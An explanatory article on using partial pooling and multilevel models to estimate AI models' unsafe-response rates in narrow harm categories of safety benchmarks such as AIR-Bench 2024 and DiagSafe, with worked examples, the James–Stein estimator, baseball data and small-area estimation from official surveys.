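# Partial pooling for fine-grained AI safety estimates: multilevel models for nested harm categories

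## Why are failure rates for narrow harm categories unreliable?

Partial pooling is a statistical method for estimating many related rates at once. Each estimate uses both its own data and the data behind the other rates, and it depends more on the others when it has little data of its own. Statisticians call the models that do this multilevel or hierarchical models. Survey agencies have used them for decades, under the name small-area estimation, to produce figures for districts where a national survey reached only a few people. Researchers who test AI systems have a similar problem, because they want to know how often a system fails at each of many narrow kinds of request but often have only a few dozen test results for each kind.

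Most of these results come from safety benchmarks. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of requests, or prompts, that testers send to a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). Most of the prompts are harmful. A grader, usually a second language model, judges whether each response is safe. The model's unsafe rate for a category is the share of its responses in that category that the grader judges unsafe.

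Benchmark designers usually sort prompts into a nested taxonomy, with broad areas of harm at the top and narrower ones below. The narrowest categories, for which the designers write the prompts, are called leaf categories, or leaves. The category directly above a leaf is its parent, and leaves under the same parent are siblings. Failure rates for each leaf help developers find the specific kinds of request that the model handles badly, which is hard to do from a single rate for the whole benchmark. But if the total number of prompts stays the same, adding more leaves means fewer prompts per leaf.

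### Leaves and prompts in three benchmarks

*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang et al., 2024) has one of the most detailed taxonomies, with four levels of 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories drawn from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. Its 5,694 prompts average about 18 for each of the 314 narrowest categories, with a range of 15 to 30. Only 5 to 10 prompts in each of these categories are distinct base prompts, and the rest are the same prompts reworded, once in an uncommon dialect and once with an appeal to authority.

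The evaluation was meant partly to give results for the narrowest categories. Within the hate speech category, most of the 22 models refused requests for hate speech about age, but many often complied when the subject was genetic information or occupation.

*SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) sorts about 21,000 questions into a three-level taxonomy of 6 domains, 16 tasks and 66 categories. The questions come from existing benchmarks and from a language model that the team trained to write harmful questions. Every category has at least 200 questions in this base set, but the special-purpose subsets have far fewer. The 5,000 questions rewritten with attack techniques average 76 per category, and they may be unevenly spread because the team chose them by how often they drew unsafe responses. The 200 questions meant for testing attack methods average 3 per category.

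A more recent benchmark, DiagSafe, falls between the two. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts its 3,489 Chinese and English prompts into 11 broad categories, 34 middle ones and 84 leaves, or about 42 prompts per leaf on average. The first part of the benchmark has 2,401 prompts, which are plain harmful requests and standard jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's safety training). The second part has 1,088 prompts that hide the harmful request inside an ordinary task, such as writing an article. The 11 models tested had unsafe rates of 2% to 33% on the first part, and 8 of them exceeded 40% on the second. A leaf's rate for disguised requests alone would be based on an average of about 13 prompts, with about half in each language.

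### What a handful of prompts can establish

A leaf's direct estimate is the unsafe rate that testers compute from its own prompts. Its true unsafe rate, which nobody observes, is the rate the model would show over an endless supply of prompts of that kind. The simplest way to relate the two is the binomial distribution, which treats each prompt as an independent draw with the same chance p of an unsafe response. With n prompts, the direct estimate then has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n) around p. For a true rate of 10% and 20 prompts, that is 6.7 percentage points, two thirds of the rate itself. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many prompts.

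Suppose a grader finds 2 unsafe responses in 20. The textbook interval takes the observed 10% and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard deviations, which gives a range from −3% to 23%. A negative rate is impossible, and the method breaks down altogether at 0 in 20, where it gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, avoids both faults. It asks which true rates would put the observed share within 1.96 standard deviations, and it computes the standard deviation from each candidate rate instead of from the observed share. Solving for the two end points gives

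(p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the observed share and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 2 unsafe responses in 20 the result runs from about 3% to 30%. A leaf with that record could be among the safest in the benchmark or it could fail on almost every third request.

A model that gives no unsafe responses in a small sample can still have a high true failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of 20 safe responses in a row is (1 − p)²⁰, which falls to 5% only when p reaches 13.9%. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the true rate after a perfect score on 20 prompts is therefore about 14%. For larger samples of n prompts, the rule of three puts this bound at roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. The rule gives 15% for 20 prompts, which is slightly too high, and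 it becomes more accurate as n grows. It also implies that ruling out a true rate of 5% takes about 60 safe responses with no unsafe ones, and ruling out 1% takes about 300.

In the DiagSafe results, Qwen3.6-27B had a 0.0% failure rate on trade secrets, a category with a single leaf. The other models' percentages are consistent with a leaf of 49 prompts, so Qwen3.6-27B's true failure rate could be as high as 6%. The result is good evidence against a gross failure, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that the model never leaks trade secrets.

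These figures are also somewhat optimistic, because similar prompts, such as rewordings of one another, provide less information than the same number of independent prompts.

Few benchmarks report any of this uncertainty. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them (79%) relied mainly or only on the proportion of responses that pass or fail, typically without a confidence interval. The review also objected to calling this proportion a probability of unsafe behaviour and preferred "observed frequency", which is a fair description of a direct estimate. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), a study of how the severity of a response relates to the severity of its prompt, does give Wilson 95% intervals for its rates. Its 1,250 pairs of prompts and responses cover only four harm categories,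 so its intervals are narrower than those of a benchmark with hundreds of leaves would be.

### The worst leaf among many

The uncertainty in each narrow category's failure rate becomes a bigger problem when readers scan all the benchmark results for the highest rates, as they usually do.

If a model has a true unsafe rate of exactly 10% in all 314 leaves, and each leaf is tested with 20 prompts, the measured rates will still vary widely by chance. Under the binomial distribution, each leaf has a 4.3% chance of showing 5 or more unsafe responses, so about 14 leaves will show a rate of 25% or higher. There is a slightly better than even chance that at least one leaf will show 35% or more, and about 38 leaves will show no unsafe responses at all. A report could list the model's worst categories and its perfect ones, but the differences between them would be noise. If the testers reran the 14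 worst leaves with fresh prompts, the rates would fall back towards 10%, and a developer who had tried a fix in the meantime would probably attribute the drop to the fix.

If one leaf instead had a true rate of 30%, its observed rate would be 25% or more about three times in four. It would then be listed with about 13 or 14 others that reached 25% by chance, and it could not be distinguished from them using the direct estimates alone. In the remaining quarter of cases, it would be missing from the list.

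More prompts per leaf help with both troubles, as the calculations below show for leaves of three sizes.

| Prompts in the leaf | Benchmark with leaves of roughly this size | 95% Wilson interval if 10% of responses are unsafe | Upper bound if none are unsafe (one-sided 95%) | Leaves out of 314 that show 25% or more if every true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | AIR-Bench 2024 | 3% to 30% | 14% | about 14 |
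| 40 | DiagSafe | 4% to 23% | 7% | 1 or 2 |
| 200 | SALAD-Bench base set | 7% to 15% | 1.5% | none |

Comparisons between models need the same caution. Li and colleagues compared three models with nearly the same overall unsafe rate on DiagSafe to find the categories where they differed most. The widest gap was in radiological and nuclear harm, a category with a single leaf, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro had an unsafe rate of 11.6% and MiniMax-M3 had 26.0%. Those percentages fit 5 unsafe responses in 43 and 13 in 50, which give overlapping Wilson intervals of about 5% to 24% and 16% to 40%. If the two sets of responses were independent samples and the models had the same true rate, a gap at least this large relative to its noise would occur about 7% of the time. This gap was also the largest of roughly 100 (three pairs of models in each of 34 categories). The models answered the same prompts, which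 may narrow the uncertainty somewhat. DeepSeek-V4-Pro may well be safer on nuclear questions, but these results are weak evidence for it.

### No pooling, complete pooling and partial pooling

When leaf estimates are noisy, one option is to report only the rate for the parent category or the whole benchmark. This is complete pooling, which gives every leaf in the group the same rate, computed from all their prompts together. The opposite is no pooling, which gives each leaf its direct estimate, computed only from its own prompts.

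Complete pooling removes most of the noise, but it can also hide a real failure. In the imaginary benchmark above, raising one leaf from 10% to 30% moves the overall rate from 10% to 10.06%. Even when pooling is limited to a parent of seven leaves, about the average size in AIR-Bench 2024, the same increase raises the pooled rate only to about 13%.

In real benchmarks, a parent category's refusal rate can be far from the rates of its leaves. Zeng and colleagues reported that Claude 3 Sonnet refused 70% of requests in the category for automated decision-making, where the prompts ask a model to make decisions that affect people's lives. It refused more than 90% of requests for social scoring but fewer than 20% of requests to decide who should get housing or a job. With 18 prompts in a leaf, 3 refusals would give a Wilson interval with an upper limit of 39%, and 17 refusals would give one with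 a lower limit of 74%. A gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few prompts.

Other gaps hidden by a parent category's average are harder to judge. The three models compared on DiagSafe differ by only 0.3 percentage points on violent and illegal activities. In one subcategory, covering animal abuse and gambling, they differ by 8.3 points, and Li and colleagues cite this as a difference that the broader category hides. The subcategory's percentages are consistent with about 125 prompts, which gives the difference between two models a standard error of around 6 points. The 8.3-point gap could therefore be a real difference or mostly noise.

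*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the same dilemma for someone planning a test. Pilditch's software package stops a test once its estimates are precise enough, and users choose how finely to group the results. Finer groups can show differences in performance that coarser groups may obscure, but they need more observations before their estimates settle.

More testing is the best remedy where testers have the resources, but the work grows quickly with the number of leaves. Bringing every leaf of AIR-Bench 2024 up to 200 prompts would take 62,800 prompts, eleven times the present number, and Zeng and colleagues typically edited each prompt by hand in two or three rounds. Running the existing prompts several times takes less work and shows how much a model's answers vary from one run to the next, but it adds no new kinds of request to the leaf.

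Partial pooling is a compromise between complete pooling and no pooling. According to a tutorial for Stan, a program for fitting statistical models, complete pooling assumes that all the items are the same, no pooling assumes that they are unrelated, and partial pooling estimates from the data how similar they are. A leaf's partially pooled estimate lies between its direct estimate and a value based on the other leaves. Statisticians call the pull towards that value shrinkage. For example, if a leaf has 5 unsafe responses in 20 and its siblings mostly sit near 10%, its partially pooled estimate would fall between 10% and 25%. The exact place depends on how many prompts the leaf has and how much the leaves differ from one another, by a formula that the next section derives. A leaf with 50 unsafe responses in 200 has the same direct estimate, but its partially pooled estimate would stay much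 closer to 25%.

Partial pooling cannot distinguish a real difference from chance using a leaf's counts alone. Suppose two sibling leaves each show 5 unsafe responses in 20, one because the AI model really fails on a quarter of such requests and the other because of an unlucky sample. Because their data are identical, both get the same estimate unless the multilevel model includes other information about them.

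## How does a multilevel model share information between sibling categories?

A multilevel model treats the true unsafe rates of sibling leaves as draws from a common distribution. It estimates that distribution from all the siblings' results and uses it to adjust each leaf's direct estimate.

### The shrinkage formula

A leaf has a true unsafe rate θ and a direct estimate y. Over repeated samples of prompts, y varies around θ with sampling variance d. The siblings' true rates vary around the parent mean m with between-leaf variance τ². We assume for now that the tester knows m, d and τ².

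A partially pooled estimate is a weighted average, w × y + (1 − w) × m, and the tester has to choose w. The estimate can miss θ because y is noisy, which adds w²d to the expected squared error. It can also miss because the leaf really does differ from its parent mean, which adds (1 − w)²τ². The total is

w²d + (1 − w)²τ²

This total is smallest where its derivative with respect to w is zero, which happens when wd = (1 − w)τ². Solving for w gives

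estimate = w × direct estimate + (1 − w) × parent mean, where w = τ² / (τ² + d)

This w is the shrinkage weight. If both distributions are normal (bell-shaped), Bayes' theorem gives a posterior distribution whose mean equals this estimate. The posterior describes how plausible each possible true rate is given the data.

The sampling variance d falls as the number of prompts n grows, and is about 0.09/n for a leaf with a true rate near 10%. The between-leaf variance τ² does not depend on n, because more testing measures the differences between leaves more precisely but does not change them. As n grows, w therefore approaches 1 and the estimate approaches the leaf's own rate. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* that this happens even when the assumptions about the other categories are wrong. They apply the formula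 to AI benchmarks using the Fay–Herriot model from survey statistics, which replaces the parent mean with a prediction from covariates (information known for every category).

The formula includes the two extremes from the previous section. A between-leaf variance of zero gives w = 0, which is complete pooling, and an infinite variance gives w = 1, which is no pooling. At the best weight, the expected squared error is w × d, so pooling helps most in the leaves where w is lowest.

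Pulling every leaf towards the same parent mean makes sense only if the siblings are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing any data, a tester has no reason to expect a higher rate in one sibling than in another. If the tester does have a reason, such as earlier AI models' failures in a particular leaf, the multilevel model should include that information.

The parent mean is itself an estimate, usually an average of the siblings' direct estimates weighted by 1/(τ² + d). A leaf with thousands of prompts has a d near zero, but its weight can never exceed 1/τ², so it cannot dominate its siblings.

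A multilevel estimate can differ greatly from a plain average. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) analysed one AI model's results on 1,257 coding tasks and 6,768 reasoning questions in *HiBayES*, which presents statistical methods and software from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The AI model succeeded on about 47% of the coding tasks and 84% of the reasoning questions. Counting every item equally gives an overall rate of about 78%, because most of the items are reasoning questions. The multilevel estimate of the overall level lay midway between the levels for the two areas.

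### Twenty prompts and a Beta(2, 18) distribution

The normal version of the formula can fail to pool small leaves. If a tester computes d from the observed rate, a leaf with 0 unsafe responses in 20 gets a d of zero and a shrinkage weight of 1, so its estimate stays at 0% with no pooling. Kawano and colleagues also note that the normal approximation for a direct estimate is weakest in the smallest categories, the ones that pooling changes most.

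The beta-binomial model is a common alternative for counts of safe and unsafe responses. The count in each leaf follows a binomial distribution, and the true rates of the siblings follow a beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1. A beta distribution with parameters α and β has mean α/(α + β).

Suppose the siblings' results imply a Beta(2, 18) distribution, which has a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. About 95% of leaves would have true rates between 1.3% and 26%, and about 1 in 100 would have a rate above 30%.

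Combining this distribution with a leaf's own data takes only addition. The Beta(2, 18) density is proportional to θ(1 − θ)¹⁷. With x unsafe responses in 20 prompts, the binomial probability is proportional to θˣ(1 − θ)²⁰⁻ˣ. Multiplying the two gives θˣ⁺¹(1 − θ)³⁷⁻ˣ, which is the density of a Beta(2 + x, 38 − x) distribution. Its mean is

pooled estimate = (2 + unsafe count) / 40

This is the rate the tester would get by adding 20 imaginary prompts, 2 with unsafe responses, to the leaf's 20 real ones.

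| Unsafe responses in 20 | Direct estimate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5% |
| 1 | 5% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 25% | 17.5% |
| 10 | 50% | 30% |

The estimate for a leaf with 10 unsafe responses falls by 20 points. A later section covers when such a drop hides a real failure.

The shrinkage formula gives the same answers. The variance of Beta(2, 18) and the sampling variance of a direct estimate from 20 prompts, averaged over the leaves, are both 0.0043, so the shrinkage weight is one half. With n prompts the weight is n/(n + 20), or 20% for 5 prompts, 67% for 40 and 91% for 200. The leaf from the previous section with 50 unsafe responses in 200 would have a pooled estimate of 52/220, or 23.6%, while the leaf with 5 in 20 would have 17.5%.

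If the siblings' rates follow Beta(2, 18), pooling reduces the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of a 20-prompt estimate from 6.5 points to 4.6. Direct estimates would need 40 prompts per leaf to be as accurate. After 20 safe responses in a row, pooling raises the point estimate from 0% to 5% but lowers the one-sided 95% upper bound to about 12%, compared with about 14% using the leaf's data alone.

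Other publications count the imaginary prompts differently. The Stan tutorial treats Beta(1, 1), a uniform distribution, as no prior data, so it would count Beta(2, 18) as 18 prompts. The estimate used here is the posterior mean, for which the relevant number is α + β, or 20.

The same kind of model works for other groupings. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) applies it to repeated tests of one fixed AI system, where each question or prompt has its own success rate drawn from a shared distribution. The paper also treats prompt templates as the units, to estimate how much performance depends on wording when testers can do only a few runs.

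### Leaves, categories and domains in one model

Benchmarks usually have more than two levels, and each level can have its own variance. The standard way to write this is a nested logistic model, which works with log odds instead of rates. The log odds of a rate p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A rate of 50% has log odds of 0, a rate of 10% has log odds of about −2.2, and every number on the scale corresponds to a rate between 0 and 1. The model can therefore add effects together without producing an impossible rate. For a leaf inside a category inside a domain, it is

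unsafe count ~ Binomial(number of prompts, p)

log(p / (1 − p)) = overall level + domain effect + category effect + leaf effect

Each effect comes from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and each level of the taxonomy has its own standard deviation. Suppose the overall level is −2.2, the domain effect is +0.4, the category effect is −0.2 and the leaf effect is +0.6. The sum is −1.4, which corresponds to an unsafe rate of about 20%. The parent category has no leaf effect, so its sum is −2.0, or about 12%.

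Data from one leaf inform the estimates for others through the effects they share. Siblings share both a category effect and a domain effect, while leaves in different categories of the same domain share only the domain effect. A high count in one leaf therefore raises its siblings' estimates most, raises the estimates for other leaves in the domain less, and has the least influence on the rest of the benchmark.

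This example uses rates instead of log odds to show how the two levels interact. The benchmark has a mean of 10%, categories differ with a standard deviation of 5 points, and leaves within a category differ as in the Beta(2, 18) example. Each leaf has 20 prompts. In one category, the direct estimates of the seven leaves average 20%. The shrinkage formula also applies to this average, using the variance of an average over seven leaves as the sampling variance. The average gets a weight of 67%, so the model estimates the category's rate at about 16.7%. A leaf in this category with no unsafe responses then gets an estimate of 8.4%, halfway between 0% and 16.7%. The same leaf in a typical category, with a rate of 10%, would get 5%.

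If the category has only one leaf, with the same direct estimate of 20%, there is much less evidence about the category. The category's own average gets a weight of about 23%, so the model estimates the category's level at 12.3% and the leaf's rate at 16.1%. Some real categories have only one leaf, such as trade secrets in DiagSafe, and pooling for them can only use more distant categories. A leaf with no prompts gets its category's estimate, and a category with no prompts gets its domain's.

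Kawano and colleagues use the same structure with a separate variance for each level of a taxonomy. If the categories at some level do not differ, that level's estimated variance falls towards zero, and the model works almost as if the level were not there. An unhelpful level therefore does little harm if the benchmark has enough categories to show that it is unhelpful.

The logistic model is a generalised linear mixed model. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) used models of this kind to analyse AI benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The models estimated the rates, each item's difficulty, and how much each source contributed to the variation in scores.

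When testers run each prompt several times, the prompts form another level below the leaf, because a prompt that gets an unsafe response once will often get one again. Luettgau and colleagues found an extreme case in GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents. On most tasks, the models either always succeeded or always failed. A beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate, fitted these results better than a binomial model with the same effects.

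### Several AI models at once

Testers often run the same benchmark on many AI models, and a multilevel model can use all of the results together. In this design, leaves are crossed with AI models, because every AI model can be tested on every leaf, whereas each leaf belongs to only one category. For one leaf and one AI model, the log odds become

overall level + domain effect + category effect + leaf effect + AI model effect + (leaf × AI model) effect

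The leaf effect now describes how hard the leaf is for AI models in general, and the AI model effect describes how safe one AI model is across all leaves. The last term, an interaction, covers failures specific to one AI model in one leaf. A fuller version would also include interactions between AI models and the broader categories.

These extra terms change the value towards which the multilevel model pulls a leaf's estimate. Suppose a new AI model has an unsafe rate of about 6% in a typical leaf, and gives 2 unsafe responses out of 20 in a leaf about forged prescriptions. If the multilevel model used only this AI model's results, it would pull the estimate for that leaf down from 10% towards its siblings' 6%. But if AI models in general fail 30% of the time in that leaf and 10% of the time in a typical leaf, the log odds for that leaf are about 1.35 higher than for a typical one. Adding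 1.35 to the new AI model's typical log odds gives a predicted rate of about 20%, so the estimate moves up instead.

The variance of the interaction determines how strong this pull is. If AI models tend to fail in the same leaves, the interactions are small and other AI models' results predict the new AI model's results well. The new AI model's own 20 prompts get more weight when the interactions are large, which happens when each AI model has its own weak points.

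Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fitted a larger crossed model to tests of AI agents (AI models that carry out tasks with tools). Their main data set had 29,923 test runs on nine benchmarks. Tasks were nested within benchmarks, and both were crossed with 54 AI models and 13 scaffolds (the software that gives an AI model its tools and carries out its actions). The crossed model had terms for each of these and their interactions.

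Most combinations had no data, and only 9 of the 54 AI models appeared on every benchmark. Hardy and colleagues warned that a multilevel model will still produce estimates for weakly supported comparisons. If two groups of AI models share no leaves, and nothing else connects them, the data cannot show whether one group scored better because its AI models are safer or because its leaves are easier, so the multilevel model's assumptions determine the comparison.

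Researchers can distinguish an interaction between a prompt and an AI model from chance only by running each prompt several times on each AI model. An interaction between a leaf and an AI model is easier to estimate because each leaf has many prompts, although 20 prompts still give only a rough estimate.

### Where the between-leaf variance comes from

In practice, testers do not know the between-leaf variance and have to estimate it. The observed rates of siblings vary for two reasons, because the true rates differ and because each direct estimate is noisy. The total variance of the observed rates is therefore about τ² + d. Since d follows from the number of prompts, the simplest estimate of τ² is

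between-leaf variance = variance of the observed rates − average sampling variance

In the Beta(2, 18) example, the observed rates would have a variance of about 0.0086. Subtracting the sampling variance of 0.0043 leaves 0.0043 as the estimated variance between categories, so the shrinkage weight is one half. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the estimate is zero.

That calculation is reliable with hundreds of leaves, but a parent category may have only seven. The variance of seven observed rates can easily be half or twice its long-run value. If the true shrinkage weight is 50% and the observed rates are roughly normal, the estimated between-leaf variance would be zero about 19% of the time with seven siblings, compared with about 39% with three and 4% with 20. With seven siblings, the estimated weight would also be above 70% about 12% of the time.

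When the estimated variance between siblings is zero, the shrinkage weight w is zero, so every sibling gets the parent mean regardless of its own results. The formula for the remaining error, w × d, also gives zero, which suggests that the tester knows each sibling's rate as precisely as the parent mean. Both results are wrong if the siblings really differ and the data were too sparse to show it.

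A multilevel model usually assumes that leaves vary by the same amount within every parent category, and estimates one variance from all of them. The 314 leaves of AIR-Bench 2024 have 45 parents, which leaves 269 independent comparisons between siblings, enough to estimate this variance well. But the four broadest categories provide only 3 independent comparisons, so the variance at the top level will be poorly estimated however many prompts each leaf has. The assumption of equal variance may also be wrong, because leaves in one category may differ much more than leaves in another.

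Hardy and colleagues had only two or three scaffolds for each of the nine benchmarks, too few to estimate the scaffolds' effects precisely, so they also fitted one model to all nine benchmarks together.

#### Empirical Bayes and full Bayes

One way to handle an uncertain variance is empirical Bayes, which estimates the shared distribution from the data and then treats that estimate as known. Polyanskiy and Wu (2021), in *Sharp regret bounds for empirical Bayes and compound decision problems*, compare this approach with an oracle that knows the true distribution, and study how quickly the gap closes as the number of observations grows. Empirical Bayes is simple and works well with many leaves. With few leaves, its estimates depend heavily on an uncertain estimate of the variance, and its intervals are too narrow because they leave out that uncertainty.

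Full Bayes gives the variance a probability distribution, called a prior, and averages the leaf estimates over the variances that fit the data. Zero may remain a plausible value, but it no longer determines every estimate. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI systems that grade short written answers, refitted its most detailed model with full Bayes to avoid overconfidence from variance estimates of zero and to stabilize results with few groups. Hardy and colleagues also chose priors that rule out implausible variances, because sparse crossed data can give unstable estimates, especially when success rates are close to 0% or 100%. The same problem arises in safety benchmarks, where most unsafe rates are close to 0%.

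A fully Bayesian model can still leave the variance between groups very uncertain. In the Stan tutorial's beta model of 18 baseball players with 45 attempts each, the shared distribution counted as much as roughly 25 to 225 imaginary attempts (80% interval), which corresponds to a weight of about 17% to 64% on a player's own record. In a logistic version, the 80% interval for the between-player standard deviation was 0.03 to 0.32, which is consistent with no differences between players. The estimate for the best player was 32% in the beta model and 29% in the logistic model.

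With so few groups, the prior on the standard deviation between them matters a lot. Luettgau and colleagues gave the standard deviation between subdomains a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 in log odds, which makes values much above 0.2 unlikely. They had 257 to 3,498 items in each subdomain, and their results suggested differences between AI models similar to those from conventional tests. With 20 prompts per leaf, the same prior could lead to nearly complete pooling. A leaf with a true rate near 10% has a sampling variance of about 0.56 in log odds, so a between-leaf standard deviation of 0.1 would give the leaf's own data a weight of about 2%. The Beta(2, 18) distribution corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.84, which gives a weight of about 56%. A benchmark with hundreds of leaves might have enough data to outweigh the prior, but one with a dozen probably would not.

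Full Bayes also takes more computation. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) notes that the posterior of a beta-binomial model with an unknown shared distribution has no closed form. Programs such as Stan therefore approximate it by drawing thousands of random samples. These samplers have trouble when the between-leaf variance is close to zero, because the leaf effects then have little room to vary. In the Stan tutorial, the most direct version of the logistic model gave 87 warnings of numerical errors that can bias the results. The standard solution, which Luettgau and colleagues also use, is to write each leaf effect as the between-leaf standard deviation multiplied by a standardised effect.

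### Total error and the error of a single leaf

Shrinkage does not depend entirely on the assumption that the true rates come from a shared distribution. In 1961, the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein proved a result about estimating several means at once, when each has one normally distributed measurement with the same known variance d. If there are at least three means, shrinking all the measurements towards any fixed value gives a lower expected total squared error than using the measurements themselves. This is true whatever the real means are. The weight on each measurement is

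1 − (k − 2)d / S

where k is the number of means and S is the sum of the squared distances between the measurements and the fixed value. Shrinking towards the average of the measurements uses k − 3 instead of k − 2 and needs at least four means.

The result holds because noise spreads measurements out. On average, the sum of squared distances from the fixed value is larger for the measurements than for the true means, by k × d. Pulling the measurements toward that value corrects some of this extra spread. The James–Stein weight also estimates τ²/(τ² + d), since a small S suggests that the measurements differ mostly by chance, so it is a form of empirical Bayes. Like the simple variance estimate above, the weight can be negative when the measurements are very close together, in which case statisticians use zero.

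Efron and Morris (1977) explained that, for three or more baseball players, there is a procedure with lower expected total error than using their separate averages, whatever the players' true abilities are. This seems paradoxical because, according to elementary statistical theory, a player's own average is the best estimate of his ability when he is considered alone.

The guaranteed improvement may be small, and its size depends on which means the tester pools. Polyanskiy and Wu give an example with ten measurements, each with a sampling variance of 1. Five lie between −2.4 and 1.5, and the other five lie between 8.3 and 10.6. Shrinking all ten towards their common average, about 4.9, gives each measurement a weight of 97%, so the estimates barely change. Shrinking each group towards its own average gives weights of 84% in the low group and 38% in the high one. A taxonomy helps in the same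 way if its categories group leaves with similar rates.

#### Eighteen baseball players

*Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) used shrinkage to predict the batting averages of 18 players in the 1970 American baseball season. A batting average is the share of a player's at-bats (attempts) that end in a hit, so an at-bat is similar to a prompt that gets either a safe or an unsafe response. The paper estimated each player's ability from 45 at-bats early in the season, then compared the estimate with his average over the rest of the season, which showed roughly how good he was. Across the paper's three applications, which included disease rates and a computer simulation, shrinkage had less than half the mean squared error of the separate averages.

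The Stan tutorial reprints the records of the 18 players, who together had hits in 26.5% of their first 45 at-bats. Applied to these records, the James–Stein formula gives each player's own average a weight of 21% and the group average the rest. Compared with using each player's own average alone, this reduces the typical error in predicting the rest of the season from 6.9 percentage points to 3.9, and the total squared error by 69%.

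| Player | First 45 at-bats | Pooled estimate | Rest of the season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberto Clemente | 40.0% | 29.4% | 34.6% |
| Thurman Munson | 17.8% | 24.7% | 31.6% |
| Ron Swoboda | 24.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |
| Ellie Rodriguez | 22.2% | 25.6% | 22.6% |

The pooled estimate was closer to the later average for 16 of the 18 players. It was worse for Swoboda and Rodriguez because their early averages happened to be close to their later ones and pooling moved the estimates away. Pooling improved Munson's estimate the most. It barely improved the estimate for Clemente, who had the best record both early and late, because his early average was 5.4 points too high and his pooled estimate was 5.2 points too low.

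A player's batting average over the rest of the season only approximates his true ability, and for some players the approximation is poor. Max Alvis had only 70 more at-bats, so his average has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Efron and Morris's early-season averages were all based on the same number of at-bats, as the original James–Stein formula requires, but leaves in a safety benchmark often have different numbers of prompts. The shrinkage formula handles this by giving each leaf its own weight, but the exact James–Stein guarantee no longer applies automatically.

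#### Which leaves gain from pooling

For a leaf with a fixed true rate, pooling reduces noise but adds bias. In the Beta(2, 18) example, the pooled estimate has half the standard deviation of the direct estimate, but on average it is halfway between the leaf's true rate and 10%. The expected squared error is the variance plus the squared bias, and it is lower for the pooled estimate when the true rate is between about 3% and 27%, and lower for the direct estimate outside that range.

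If the siblings follow Beta(2, 18), about 86% of leaves have true rates inside the range of 3% to 27%. Another 12% have true rates below 3%, and pooling tends to make them look less safe than they are. The remaining 2% have true rates above 27%, and pooling tends to make them look safer than they are. Total error still falls because the gains in the other leaves are larger than the losses, but the leaves in that last 2% are the most important ones for a safety test to find.

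## What does small-area estimation in official surveys teach, and how far does the analogy hold?

*Small Area Estimation Methods, Applications and Practical Demonstration*, a course by Rao and Molina, gives the example of a survey that interviews 10,000 people, with every American equally likely to be selected. It would include about 1,207 people from California, but only 22 from Washington DC and 18 from Wyoming. AIR-Bench 2024 also has an average of 18 prompts per leaf.

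Survey statisticians call any group they want a figure for a "domain". Domains are often places, but the *Short Guide for Small Area Estimation in Household Surveys* from ESCWA, a United Nations commission for western Asia, also counts socio-economic subgroups, so harm categories can be domains too. Rao and Molina call a domain small if the standard error of its direct estimate is more than 20% of the true value. Nearly every leaf in a safety benchmark is small by this rule. A leaf with a true unsafe rate of 10% needs at least 225 prompts to avoid being small, and one with a rate of 2% needs at least 1,225.

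Statisticians usually try to improve the sample before they turn to a model. The Canadian Labour Force Survey once allocated its 59,000 households to give the best provincial figures, which left relative standard errors of up to 17.7% in the regions used for unemployment insurance. A new design assigned 42,000 households to the provincial figures and 17,000 to the regional ones. The highest regional error fell to 9.4%, while the error for Ontario rose from 2.8% to 3.2% and the national error from 1.4% to 1.5%. A benchmark designer could make the same trade by moving effort from leaves with many prompts to leaves with few. Users still tend to ask for finer breakdowns than the designers planned, so some small domains remain.

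### Direct, synthetic and composite estimates

Survey statisticians make a direct estimate by weighting each respondent in the domain by the inverse of their chance of selection, so a person with a 1 in 1,000 chance counts for 1,000 people. Over repeated samples, the weighted total is right on average, whatever the population looks like, but only if everyone's chance of selection is known.

A synthetic estimate takes a figure from a larger group and applies it to the domain, assuming the two are alike. The simplest version gives every district the national rate, which is complete pooling. A better version divides people into types. Statisticians used the 9,941 births in the 1980 US National Natality Survey to compute national jaundice rates for 25 types of birth, defined by the mother's race and age and the birth order. They multiplied each rate by the number of Pennsylvania births of that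 type and added the results, which gave an estimate of 33,806 jaundiced newborns out of 156,799 births, or 21.6%. This method assumes only that births of the same type have the same rate in every state. A tester could do the same with prompts by computing one unsafe rate for plain requests and another for disguised ones, then weighting the two by each leaf's mix of plain and disguised requests.

State birth records contain the true values for some other characteristics, so statisticians could check the synthetic estimates in five states. In Montana, 5.6% of babies had a low birth weight, and the synthetic estimate of 6.3% was closer than the direct estimate of 9.2%. But the synthetic estimates hid real differences between states. The true share of babies with a low Apgar score (a quick check of a newborn's health) ranged from 7.9% in Pennsylvania to 11.6% in Montana, while the synthetic estimate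 was 9.4% in four of the five states and 9.7% in the other.

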